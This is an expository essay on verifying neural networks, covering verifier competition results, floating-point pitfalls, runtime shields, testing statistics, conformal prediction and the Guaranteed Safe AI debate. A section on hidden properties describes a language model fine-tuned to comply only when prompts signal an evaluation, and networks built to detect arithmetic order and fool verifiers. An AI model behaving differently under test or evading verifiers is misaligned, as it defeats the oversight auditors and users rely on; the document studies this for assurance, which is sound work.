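Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) point out in *Reluplex* that finding a violation of a property of a ReLU network is an NP-complete problem. This means that a computer can quickly check a proposed counterexample by running the network on it, and that a fast method for finding violations would also give a fast method for every other problem whose solutions are quick to check.

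To see why finding one is hard, consider 3-SAT, a classic NP-complete problem. It asks whether some choice of true and false satisfies a formula such as

(a or b or not c) and (not a or c or d)

A small network can represent this formula. Each variable becomes an input between 0 (false) and 1 (true). For the first bracket, one unit computes

ReLU(1 − a − b − (1 − c))

which is 1 if all three conditions in the bracket are false and 0 if at least one is true. The inputs could also take values in between, such as 0.5, so the network adds a penalty for each variable:

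a − ReLU(2a − 1)

This penalty is 0 when a is 0 or 1 and positive in between. The output y is the sum of the bracket units and penalties. It can reach 0 only if every input is 0 or 1 and every bracket is satisfied, so the property "y is positive for every input" holds exactly when the formula has no solution. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly, and P would equal NP.

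Until October 2026, many researchers also assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, under which the time needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables. OpenAI and then Anthropic refuted it. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives an algorithm whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than the number of variables.

The refutation of the hypothesis removes some limits on how fast neural networks can be verified. A ReLU network with d inputs, ℓ layers and at most n units in each hidden layer divides its input space into at most roughly n^((ℓ−1)d) regions and is linear within each. The simplest exact methods check these regions one by one. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) proved in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that the running time of this approach is essentially the best possible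 if the hypothesis is true. Since the hypothesis is false, their argument no longer rules out a much faster method. Their NP-hardness proofs still hold because they don't depend on the hypothesis, and P versus NP remains open.

The new algorithms do not help today's verifiers. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculates that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, a size no computer could store.

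### The ACAS Xu networks

The best-known early proofs concerned ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers had built a prototype from 45 neural networks, each with 300 ReLU units. The networks take the speed and course of the aircraft and of a nearby intruder as input, and output either "clear of conflict" or an instruction to turn. Earlier verifiers could handle only very small networks, such as those with one layer of 10 to 20 hidden units.

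Katz and colleagues extended the simplex method, the standard algorithm for linear programming. Their verifier, Reluplex, starts with trial values that may break the ReLU equations and corrects those values step by step. It splits a unit into its active and inactive cases only when necessary, so it can often ignore most units. Katz and colleagues used it to prove, for example, that the networks always output "clear of conflict" when the intruder is far enough away, and never do so when the intruder is close and on a collision course.

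In those early experiments, a single question could take days, and some runs never finished. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three verifiers now answer all 186 standard ACAS Xu questions within the limit of 116 seconds per question. The property being checked holds in 139 cases and fails in 47.

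These networks are unusually well suited to verification because they have only five inputs, each a physical quantity. An engineer can therefore write a condition such as "the intruder is far away" directly as a range of numbers.

### What verifiers could prove in 2026

The main part of the 2026 competition had 3,373 questions about 467 networks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound on a graphics processor. It answered 3,164 questions (94%), 1,982 with proofs and 1,182 with counterexamples. The table shows its results on some of the tasks.

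| Task | Weights per network | Questions | Answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small control systems, safety in every state | 1,000–4,000 | 12 | 100% |
| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 1,080 | 100% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 | 100% |
| Image recognition, small transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 61.5% |
| Image recognition, 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 80% |
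| Image recognition, VGG16 | 138 million | 18 | 100% |

Difficulty evidently depends on more than the number of weights. The VGG16 questions ranged from changes to a single pixel to changes across the whole image, and a smaller region is usually easier to cover. The overall share of 94% also depends on which questions were chosen. Some contributors had removed questions that a simple method could answer, and all contributors had to keep within time limits.

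Most questions about images concern robustness, meaning that the network's answer stays the same when the input changes slightly. Other questions concern whether a controller keeps a system stable, whether a prediction error stays within bounds, or whether an output is monotonic, meaning that it moves in only one direction as an input rises. Monotonicity would be useful to a lender, who could try to prove that one more paid month never changes "stable income" from "yes" to "no". In an additional set of 50 monotonicity questions about the ACAS Xu networks, four verifiers found a violation every time.

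### Wrong answers from verifiers

A verifier is sound if it never reports a proof of a false property. Eight of the thirteen verifiers in the competition gave at least one answer that Ladner and colleagues counted as incorrect. Their count combines false answers with missing counterexamples, so it does not show how many verifiers were unsound. Agate accounts for 955 of the 1,135 cases, and its developer mentions a late bug that produced invalid counterexamples. α,β-CROWN had one incorrect answer, on a set of questions designed to hide counterexamples from the usual search methods. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had no incorrect answers. Its developers wrote it in two months with Anthropic's Claude Code.

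These counts probably miss some errors, because the organisers do not know the right answer to most questions. If two verifiers disagree, the one that reports a violation must supply a valid counterexample. A false proof therefore passes unless another verifier finds a counterexample. One exception is a set of 100 networks that encode 3-SAT formulas, for which the answers are known in advance.

On the questions about small transformers, a verifier called ACT reported that the property held for all 200, while α,β-CROWN could prove it for only 123. Nobody produced a counterexample, so ACT received full marks. But the contributors had already removed the images for which they could find counterexamples, and they warn that this set may not reveal unsound verifiers. Another entrant, SobolBox, infers the range of outputs from samples, and its developer describes its positive results as "high-confidence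 but unsound". The competition still counted 204 of them as verified. An auditor who is told that a network is "verified" should therefore ask which program verified it and whether that program's method amounts to a proof.

Independently checking the proof itself would be better, as is done with Lean proofs in mathematics. Some verifiers can output a certificate that lists the cases they split and the calculation that rules out each one. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) explains that checking such a certificate is much simpler than finding the proof. However, the certificate may be very long. A counterexample is a short proof that a property is false. If every true property also had a short proof, then NP would equal coNP, which is a major open question in complexity theory.

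The checker also has to be reliable. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) notes that the original checker for the verifier Marabou uses rounded arithmetic itself. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) presents a replacement that its developers formally proved correct. The competition does not yet require certificates, though the organisers name this as a long-term goal.

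### Transformers and language models

Language models are transformers, which are harder to verify than plain ReLU networks even at the same size. A transformer decides how much weight to give each part of its input with a function called softmax, which turns scores s₁, s₂ and so on into shares that add up to 1:

shareᵢ = exp(sᵢ) ÷ (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + …)

This function is curved, so splitting the problem into a finite number of cases does not make it linear. Verifiers have to bound the curve from above and below, and work such as *Vertex-Softmax* (2026) aims to tighten those bounds.

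The competition's small transformers have two or three layers. Their designers deliberately kept them shallow and narrow, and replaced one standard component with one that is easier to analyse. They sort only about 60% of ordinary test images into the correct one of ten classes. The competition included no large language models. An open language model with 27 billion weights is about 350,000 times as large as these transformers, and it reads thousands of tokens instead of one small picture.

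*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) uses formal language theory, which studies simpler, well-understood models of computation, to predict what a given architecture can and cannot do. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) seeks limits on the probability of unsafe behaviour, a weaker aim than proving that it never occurs. *BEAVER* (2025) presents a deterministic verifier for language models.

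For a single prompt, a program can compute a guaranteed range for the probability of an answer without random sampling. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so the program can follow the most likely continuations and add up their probabilities. Suppose the lender's model reads the translator's statements, and the continuations explored so far answer "no" with a total probability of 40% and "yes" with 55%. The probability of "no" must then lie between 40% and 45%, whatever the remaining continuations contain. An auditor would then know that a rerun could easily have produced the opposite answer. The range would not apply to another applicant, whose statements form a different prompt.

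### Small regions around known inputs

Most proofs about images cover only tiny changes to one picture. For the small transformers, each colour value may change by 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary digital image. Each picture needs its own proof, which cannot be produced before the picture is taken.

Properties are harder to prove over larger regions of inputs. Ladner and colleagues report results for image classifiers trained to make proofs easier. One classifies 83.5% of ordinary test images correctly, but a verifier could prove that it stays correct under all changes of up to 2/255 for only 66.0%. When the developers trained the same design for changes of up to 8/255, these figures were 57.2% and 35.5%. A lender that insisted on proofs covering larger changes might therefore have to accept a less accurate network.

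A verifier might prove that the network would still refuse the translator if every payment in her statements changed by up to €50. This would be useful evidence that the refusal did not depend on a trivial difference. But the proof would not show that her income is unstable, because a network can assess freelancers badly and still do so consistently.

Networks with few inputs can avoid this limit. The competition's control systems have two to six inputs, and the proofs cover every state within the system's bounds. The same approach could perhaps verify a lender's network that reads a short table, which is another advantage of turning bank statements into meaningful columns.

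### Properties of raw inputs

A verifier needs the region X as a formula over the network's numerical inputs. Such a formula is easy to write for ACAS Xu, but no short rule about pixels can define a pedestrian, which is largely why developers use a network to detect one.

One solution is to put an image generator in front of the network. In one of the competition's tasks, a generator produces pictures of the road ahead from five numbers: the distance to another vehicle and four values that control the surroundings. A second network estimates the distance from the picture. The verifier treats both networks as one and tries to prove that the estimate stays close to the true distance. Any proof covers only pictures that the generator can produce, and real roads may look different.

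The sentence classifiers have a similar limitation. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the verifiers check only the small network that reads this list. Each region they check is a box containing the lists for one sentence and several rewordings of it. Verifiers found violations in 662 of the 1,080 boxes, but a violating point inside a box may not correspond to any real sentence. A proof also does not cover a rewording whose numbers lie outside the box.

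The lender would have the same difficulty with the claim that the layout of the statements makes no difference. An engineer could write a program that presents the same transactions in twenty banks' layouts and verify the network on the program's output. The proof would apply only to those twenty layouts, and if a bank redesigned its statements, it would not cover the new layout.

### Rounded arithmetic

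Proofs usually treat a network as a function of exact numbers, but computers round. In common 32-bit arithmetic, which keeps about seven significant digits, the order of a calculation can change its result:

(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0

(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1

In the first line, the computer rounds the sum back to 100,000,000, and the 1 disappears. Different processors and software may add the same numbers in different orders, so the same weights can produce different outputs.

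Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that detect the order and precision of the calculations and change their behaviour accordingly. These networks misled every verifier tested. A dishonest supplier could use such a network to pass verification and then behave differently on the lender's computers. In an honestly trained network, rounding errors are more likely to matter when an output is very close to its limit. Szász and colleagues argue that proofs about the rounded calculation are possible in principle but require much more computation.

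To deal with this, the competition's organisers run each counterexample on a fixed version of the software. If the output meets the conditions for a violation only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the verifier that found the counterexample is not penalised, but the counterexample does not count against another verifier's proof. The organisers accept that such borderline cases depend on how the network is run. An auditor should therefore check that the lender runs the network on the hardware, software version and numerical precision that the proof covers.

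### Runtime shields

Engineers can also check each action a network proposes instead of proving properties of the network itself. A program called a shield compares the proposed action with a formal specification before the action is executed, and blocks or replaces it if it would break a rule. This works for networks of any size because the shield doesn't analyse their weights.

Checking only the next moment is often not enough. Consider a car that drives at up to 20 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle and can brake at 5 metres per second squared. It needs

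20² ÷ (2 × 5) = 40 metres

to stop. A shield that intervened only just before a collision would be too late. If it checks ten times a second, the car travels up to 2 metres between checks, so the shield has to brake once the obstacle is less than 42 metres away. At every check, either the car can continue for another tenth of a second and still have room to stop, or the shield brakes in time. This rules out a collision with the obstacle whatever the network proposes.

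The guarantee depends on the measured distance being right. If the sensor can be wrong by up to 5 metres, the shield must brake at a measured distance of 47 metres. If another neural network detects obstacles and misses a pedestrian, no safety margin helps. The guarantee also depends on the road being dry, since a car that can brake at only 2 metres per second squared would need 100 metres to stop. Marra and colleagues note that shields in general depend on such assumptions, that uncertain perception may allow only probabilistic guarantees, and that planning further ahead can require far more computation. A shield also works during training, where it can stop the system from causing accidents as it learns.

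In the loan example, a shield could allow a refusal only if the network's answer is "no" and the debt ratio exceeds 40%. This would stop a language model from refusing an applicant with a recorded ratio of 30%, but it would not have helped the translator, because the register listed her ratio as 45% and the network's answer was "no".

A lender's shield also has no obviously safe fallback like braking, because wrongly refusing a loan and wrongly granting one can both do harm. It could send blocked decisions to a loan officer. If it also logged every proposal it blocked, an auditor could count how often the model proposed refusing applicants whom the policy protects.

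## What a guarantee of accuracy would require

The lender would have refused the translator even with a shield, because the debt register was out of date. The lender could still call its system "guaranteed", a word that can refer to any of three claims.

| Claim | What an auditor compares | The translator's refusal |
|---|---|---|
| The system follows its rules | The trace with the rules in force that day | It did |
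| The system meets its specification | Every possible output with the formal requirement | It did, if the requirement concerns recorded debts |
| The system is right about the world | Its answers with the facts | It was wrong about her debts |

A system is accurate only if it is right about the world. If the lender's software contains a limit of 40% where the policy has 50%, the system follows its own rules but violates its specification. If the software is correct but the debt register is out of date, the system meets its specification but refuses the wrong people. A computer can compare a program with a rule or a formula because all of these are texts, but it can't work out from them that one of the translator's loans ended in March. Somebody has to find that out, so evidence of accuracy comes mainly from checking cases and counting mistakes.

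### How many clean cases a claim needs

Suppose a system errs on each case with probability p, independently of the other cases. The chance that it makes no errors in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. An auditor who has seen n cases without an error can rule out, with 95% confidence, every p that would make such a clean run less than 5% likely. The largest p that remains satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

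because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 300 clean cases, the auditor can claim an error rate of at most 1%. A claim of at most 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 clean cases. If the test turns up a single error, the 3 becomes 4.74, and the same claim takes about 47,000 cases.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a test driver having to intervene, and concludes that the car probably fails less than once per million miles. By the rule of three, however, the test supports only an upper limit of about three failures per million miles, at 95% confidence. A car that averaged one failure per million miles would still have a 37% chance of completing a million miles without any.

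Testing cannot practically demonstrate very low failure rates. In 1993, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA examined life-critical software, such as flight controls, which typically has a target of one failure per billion hours. Showing by testing that software meets this target would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Running a thousand copies side by side would reduce this to 340 years.

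Redundancy could justify a claim of very high reliability if the components failed independently. Two components that each fail in one hour out of 100,000 would then fail together in one hour out of ten billion. But two separately written programs may well fail on the same difficult inputs. Butler and Finelli pointed out that nobody can establish independence at this level by experiment, because that would take as much testing as testing the original claim directly.

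No lender needs an error rate as low as one in a billion, but the same arithmetic limits what an auditor can claim about small groups of applicants. If 5% of applicants are freelancers, a test of 30,000 cases with no errors includes only 1,500 freelancers. The auditor can then claim an error rate of at most 1 in 500 for freelancers, compared with 1 in 10,000 for all applicants.

### What the count assumes

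The rule of three requires independent cases. Suppose the 30,000 files come from 20 banks, and the network misreads either every statement with a given layout or none. The test then amounts to 20 trials, and up to 14% of layouts could still cause errors.

A guarantee also requires correct labels. If the checkers miss half of the errors, the limit doubles to 6 ÷ n. If they wrongly mark one answer in a thousand as an error, they will raise about 30 false alarms across the 30,000 files, and somebody has to investigate each one before the lender can claim that the test found no errors.

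A guarantee of accuracy requires future cases to resemble the tested ones. Dalrymple and colleagues note that people may drive more aggressively around self-driving cars once they are used to them, which would make the cars' earlier safety record less reliable. The system can cause such a shift itself. Once applicants learn that the lender counts months with income, some will ask clients to spread their payments over more months.

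Finally, the system has to stay the same. A lender with 100,000 applications a year that retrains its network every month sees about 8,300 applications per version. Even if it checked every answer and found no errors, it could only claim that the version's error rate was no higher than about 1 in 2,800, and by then it would be about to replace that version. Results from earlier versions are relevant, but using them means assuming that retraining did not make the network less accurate.

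### Decisions whose right answer nobody observes

Some labels never become available. Suppose the lender approves 80,000 of its 100,000 applicants, and 4% of these borrowers default. That makes 3,200 wrong approvals. The 20,000 refused applicants never have a chance to repay, so the number of wrong refusals could be anything from 0 to 20,000. Between 3.2% and 23.2% of all decisions are wrong, and ten more years of the same kind of records would not narrow that range.

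An experiment can narrow the range. Suppose the lender approves 300 randomly chosen applicants it would otherwise have refused, and 120 of them repay. The share of all refused applicants who would have repaid is then probably between 34% and 46%, and the overall share of wrong decisions is probably between about 10% and 12%. The other 180 applicants default, and the lender still can't tell whether the translator would have repaid.

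A cheaper substitute is to check whether refused applicants repaid loans from other lenders. But those lenders may have chosen these applicants because something in their files made them look safer, and the interest rates on the loans may have made repayment easier or harder.

The problem varies with the kind of decision. An agency that accuses somebody of benefit fraud can investigate whether the person really hid income, as Michigan eventually did. A hospital that gives a patient one treatment never sees how the same patient would have done on another. In lending, the facts behind a decision are much easier to check than the decision itself. An auditor can find out what the translator owed on the day she applied, whether or not she got the loan.

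### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which outputs a set of answers instead of one, comes with a mathematical guarantee of how often the set contains the right answer, and it works with any network. For 95% coverage, the lender could proceed like this:

1. Collect 999 files that played no part in training and for which people have established the right answer.
2. Give each file a score, equal to 1 minus the probability that the network assigned to the right answer. High scores mean bad mistakes.
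3. Sort the scores and take the 950th smallest as the threshold. Suppose it is 0.7.
4. For a new applicant, include every answer whose score would be at most 0.7, which means every answer the network considers at least 30% likely.

If the network gives the translator's "no" a probability of 61% and "yes" 39%, her set contains both answers.

The proof starts from the assumption that the new applicant and the 999 earlier ones are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the thousand people was equally likely. The new applicant's score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000, so it has a 95% chance of being among the 950 lowest. This holds even if the network is bad, but a bad network produces many sets with both answers.

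The 95% is an average over everyone. If coverage is 97% for nine tenths of applicants and 77% for the remaining tenth, then

0.9 × 97% + 0.1 × 77% = 95%

and the guarantee holds exactly. If freelancers are that tenth, the set misses the right answer for almost one freelancer in four. The lender can fix this by calculating a separate threshold for freelancers, provided it has enough labelled freelancers and has thought of them as a group. It can't do the same for every possible combination of traits, because most combinations occur once or never.

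The figure also counts sets containing both "yes" and "no", which are always right. The accuracy of definite answers is therefore lower, though the two are easy to confuse. If 40% of applicants get a set with both answers, all the mistakes fall on the other 60%, and about 8% of the definite answers are wrong. An auditor should also ask for the error rate among definite answers.

### Hidden properties that tests cannot rule out

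In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars detected the official emissions test and turned on full emissions controls only during the test. Repeating the laboratory test would have produced more good results. Researchers had discovered the higher emissions by measuring them on the road.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, turns this problem into a theorem about language models. A model's response may depend on the conversation so far and on a signal z that is correlated with being tested, such as the style of the prompt. The theorem makes three assumptions: the test covers a finite set of situations, models can make their responses depend on z, and there are two models that respond identically in every test situation but differently elsewhere. The probability of a particular test record is

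sum over z of P(z | test) × P(each question | conversation so far) × P(each response | conversation so far, z)

and every factor is the same for both models. Each possible record is therefore equally likely whichever model produced it, and no analysis of the records can tell the models apart.

The theorem depends mostly on the assumption that such a pair of models exists, and it does not show how often ordinary training produces one. Santos-Grueiro shows that one can be made by ordinary fine-tuning of a small open model, Llama-3.2-3B. The fine-tuned version complied when the prompt openly signalled an evaluation and behaved differently in equivalent contexts without that signal.

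The rule of three can mislead when test cases differ from those met in use. In a simulated example, an agent has to cross a grid without stepping into lava. Blue guardrails surround the safe bridge in all 1,000 test layouts, but half of the layouts in use have no guardrails. One agent always avoids the lava. Another follows the safe path where guardrails are dense and otherwise takes a shortcut through the lava. Both pass all 1,000 tests, which would normally support a failure rate of at most 0.3%, but the second agent can fail in about half of the layouts it meets in use.

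The danger is smaller if the model can hardly tell a test from ordinary use. Santos-Grueiro proves that the probability of any action can differ between the two by at most

√(2 × information that z carries about being tested)

with information measured in natural units, where 0.693 means that z settles the question completely. A leak of 0.005, less than 1% of that, still allows a difference of 10 percentage points. The formula is hard to apply because nobody knows how much information a modern model can extract from a prompt.

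A lender's auditor can draw a random sample of decisions the lender has already made, so the system could not have singled out the audited cases for different treatment. The sample fairly measures past behaviour, but it does not rule out a hidden rule that no applicant has triggered yet.

Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that laws increasingly rely on tests to verify claims of this kind. They examined 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks and found that none of their seven main examples consistently limits itself to claims that outsiders can verify with the access they have. Both work at Lexsi Labs, an AI company, and they checked only four of the 21 documents against the original text.

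Even so, they consider testing sufficient for several claims. It can establish limits on bias and on how much small changes to an input affect the output. It can also show that a system has some capability, since one success is proof. But they think testing alone cannot show that a model has no hidden objective or does not deceive. For those claims, they want evidence from inside the model, though they concede that the methods for obtaining it are not yet mature enough to establish the claims on their own.

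An auditor can test the lender's claim that "approval rates for men and women differ by less than two percentage points." Testing sample files cannot prove a claim about absence, such as "the network never uses nationality." An auditor can change the nationality in a thousand files and see no effect, but the network may still use it in some combination of facts that none of those files contained.

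### The argument for Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want developers to replace reliance on tests with proofs about consequences. They call this family of approaches Guaranteed Safe AI. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AI systems in safety-critical roles should meet standards at least as strict as those for aircraft and nuclear power plants.
2. Tests alone cannot show that a system meets such standards.
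3. A world model, which is a mathematical description of how a system's outputs affect the world, can predict the consequences of an output.
4. A safety specification can define which consequences are acceptable.
5. A verifier can prove that the system, or each of its outputs, meets the specification according to the world model. The result is a certificate that other people can check.
6. A system with such a certificate is safe to the degree that the certificate quantifies.

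The standard in premise 1 is a policy choice. The rule of three and the problem of hidden properties strongly support premise 2. Dalrymple and colleagues add an engineering example. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a deeper theory of structures later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

Premise 3 separates this proposal from proofs about a neural network alone, which cover the network's inputs and outputs but not what happens afterwards. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from a trained black-box simulator, which they consider too weak, through causal models that human experts have fully audited, to models formally derived from the laws of physics. They require the model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification, and to err on the side of caution where feasible. Such a model is conceivable for a braking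 car, but a lender's model would have to describe how people's finances develop with and without a loan.

Words such as "harm" are hard to define in a specification. One answer is to specify the whole system rather than its parts. For example, engineers can define a collision exactly even if they can't define a pedestrian in terms of pixels.

Premise 5 is the most attractive part of the design. The AI system can be completely opaque, because it only has to propose a plan together with a proof, and a small program called a gatekeeper checks the proof before the plan takes effect. As with Lean proofs, checking a proof is much easier than finding one, and can take only a few hundred lines of code. This premise looks stronger now than in 2024 because AI systems have become much better at finding proofs, as the computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 shows.

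### A proof of one in a million with a doubtful model

The step to the conclusion is weaker than it looks. Suppose a certificate proves that the probability of serious harm is at most one in a million according to the world model, and that there is a 1% chance that the model is inadequate. Then

P(harm) ≤ 0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 1.0001%

The proof supports an upper limit of about 1% on the risk. A stronger proof, with a bound of one in a billion, would lower that limit only to 1.0000001%. The true risk may be far smaller, since an inadequate model doesn't always lead to harm, but claiming a smaller number requires a separate argument that the certificate doesn't support.

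Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge the point in a footnote about plans with many steps. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a plan that is provably safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε = 0.0001, that is 99% for a hundred steps but 37% for ten thousand. They reply that any approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This helps an auditor, who can dispute a written assumption, but it doesn't make the assumption more likely to be true. To find out how often the model is wrong, people have to compare its predictions with observations, and the rule of three applies to those comparisons too.

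### The critics and the replies

Hatfield-Dodds (2024) maintains a widely used tool for testing software and likes formal verification, but argues mainly in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that a world model only moves the problem. Developers then have to convince people that the model matches reality, and might do better to ask directly what could go wrong. Hatfield-Dodds also argues that the weights of large networks are impossible to reason about, and that proving synthetic DNA safe for humans would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

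Another critic, Andrew Dickson, gives the example of the Perseverance Mars lander. Engineers had verified that its software would run as designed, but had no proof that the craft would land. Dickson also argues that accurate predictions need detailed measurements of the starting conditions, and asks how anyone would know that a proof describes "this machine", with its particular wiring and possible defects.

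Nora Ammann, who worked with Dalrymple, quotes and answers both critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). She argues that the world model must be sound but need not be exact. It can correctly imply that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees even if no one knows the temperature or every starting condition. For a virus, the model need not simulate a human body. It could check whether any viral protein can help the virus enter a human cell and reject every sequence whose proteins might, though this would also block some useful gene therapies. The weights of large networks do not matter, because the proofs concern the world model. To verify the machine's identity, Ammann suggests cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware.

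Steve Omohundro, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, offers a more modest reading of the DNA example in the comments. A safety board would list the permitted sequences, and the proof would show only that the machine meets this specification by making nothing else. This is much more achievable because the board would handle the biology and remain responsible for the accuracy of the list.

A sound model doesn't have to be exact, but somebody still has to show that the temperature cannot reach 60. A model can also be too cautious to be useful. One that allows any default rate from 0% to 60% among refused applicants is probably sound, but the lender can't base a useful guarantee on it. Hatfield-Dodds, replying to Ammann, doubts that models can feasibly be both sound and informative for the systems people worry about. Hatfield-Dodds also complains that supporters cite closed, well-understood domains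 when they discuss feasibility, but the dangers of general AI when they discuss importance.

Ammann accepts part of this, saying that the approach suits electrical grids and supply chains, but not chatbots or problems that depend on what particular individuals do. Credit decisions about individuals seem to belong in the unsuitable group. Ammann also proposes monitoring systems in use and switching to a simpler backup controller if observations depart from the model. Hatfield-Dodds finds this sensible but pointless for anyone who really has a guarantee. That objection shows why the word "guaranteed" misleads people, but it goes too far, because anyone relying on a guarantee that depends on a model should keep checking the model.

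### The UK's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest attempt to build such systems is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) that runs from mid-2024 to late 2027. It originally aimed to demonstrate AI with mathematical safety guarantees in areas such as energy and transport, and so build support for putting powerful AI behind gatekeepers.

The programme has since moved towards software. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explains that it stopped choosing a team to train specialised AI for the purpose because ordinary frontier models were improving so fast that they would probably acquire the necessary skills anyway. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* reports that the programme also dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications, though existing projects, including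 one on pharmaceutical supply chains, were to run to completion. Ammann is now the director and Dalrymple an adviser.

The current plan, which Ammann set out in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026, moves the £18 million meant for specialised AI into open-source tools for writing and checking formal models. Ammann concedes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The first applications are in cybersecurity, where an earlier American defence programme set a good precedent. In that programme, verified components such as the seL4 microkernel, the core of an operating system, withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter.

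This is a sensible choice, because software's behaviour is far easier to model than a power grid's or a borrower's. But success there will be only weak evidence that guarantees are possible in the physical world, and Hatfield-Dodds's request for a demonstration of those has not been met. Ammann also expects that people will have to concentrate on the specifications and assumptions as AI produces more of the proofs. The plan suggests that it may be necessary to verify the consistency of scientific models with uncertain causes instead of their correctness.

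### Assurance cases

Engineers in safety-critical industries seldom rely on one kind of evidence. They write an assurance case, also called a safety case when it concerns safety, which is a structured argument that a system is acceptable for a particular use. It starts with a claim, divides it into smaller claims, and attaches evidence to each. Zou (2026), in *What Today’s "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, describes how analysis, testing and monitoring contribute to such an argument throughout a system's life. A case for the lender might begin like this:

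```
CLAIM: at most 3% of refusals rest on a wrong fact or a misapplied rule
├─ The engine applies the rule correctly
│     evidence: proof that the code meets its specification
├─ At most 1% of refusals use a wrong debt figure
│     evidence: 300 refusals checked with creditors, no errors
├─ At most 2% of refusals use a wrong "stable income = no"
│     evidence: 150 refusals checked by hand, no errors
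└─ These figures still apply
      evidence: unchanged software, monthly checks for unusual files
```

The limits add up to 3% even if the two kinds of error tend to occur together. But each count supports its limit with 95% confidence, so the auditor can be only 90% confident that both hold. If the translator's file is among the 300, the limit for debts rises from 1% to about 1.6%, and the main claim fails.

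It would take less work to check both facts in each of 100 refusals. If none contains an error, the rule of three directly supports the 3% limit with 95% confidence. Separate evidence for each branch is still useful because it shows the lender what to repair. If the debt branch fails, the lender needs a better register, and retraining the network would waste money.

The example doesn't address whether 40% is a fair limit. Sampling can't settle that, so a fuller case would cite the credit committee's reasons and the law. The example also omits how many refused applicants would have repaid, and the lender would need the experiment with random approvals to find out. An assurance case can include both judgments and measurements, but it doesn't make the judgments measurable, so an auditor should be suspicious of a single overall percentage that combines them.

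The parts also have to use the same definitions. Zou warns that tests, simulations, monitors and safety cases may rest on different ideas of uncertainty or acceptable risk. If the people who check the debts count half of a joint mortgage and the rule counts all of it, the two branches together do not support the claim, even if each is well supported. Zou adds that assurance needs answers to causal questions, such as how safety changes when visibility worsens during a journey.

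Seth and Sankarapu accept assurance cases for limited claims but doubt that they can establish that a system has no hidden objectives. They think aviation can rely on assurance cases partly because engineers understand how aircraft fail and physics limits what an aircraft can do.

Even in aviation, a safety case can be badly wrong. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, reported in 2009 that the case was full of errors and had missed the dangers that caused the fire. Many of the people involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown successfully for thirty years, so they treated the case as paperwork. A lender that writes its own assurance case has a similar reason to look only for evidence that supports it. The auditor should therefore choose which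 files to check and include complaints such as the translator's alongside the random sample.
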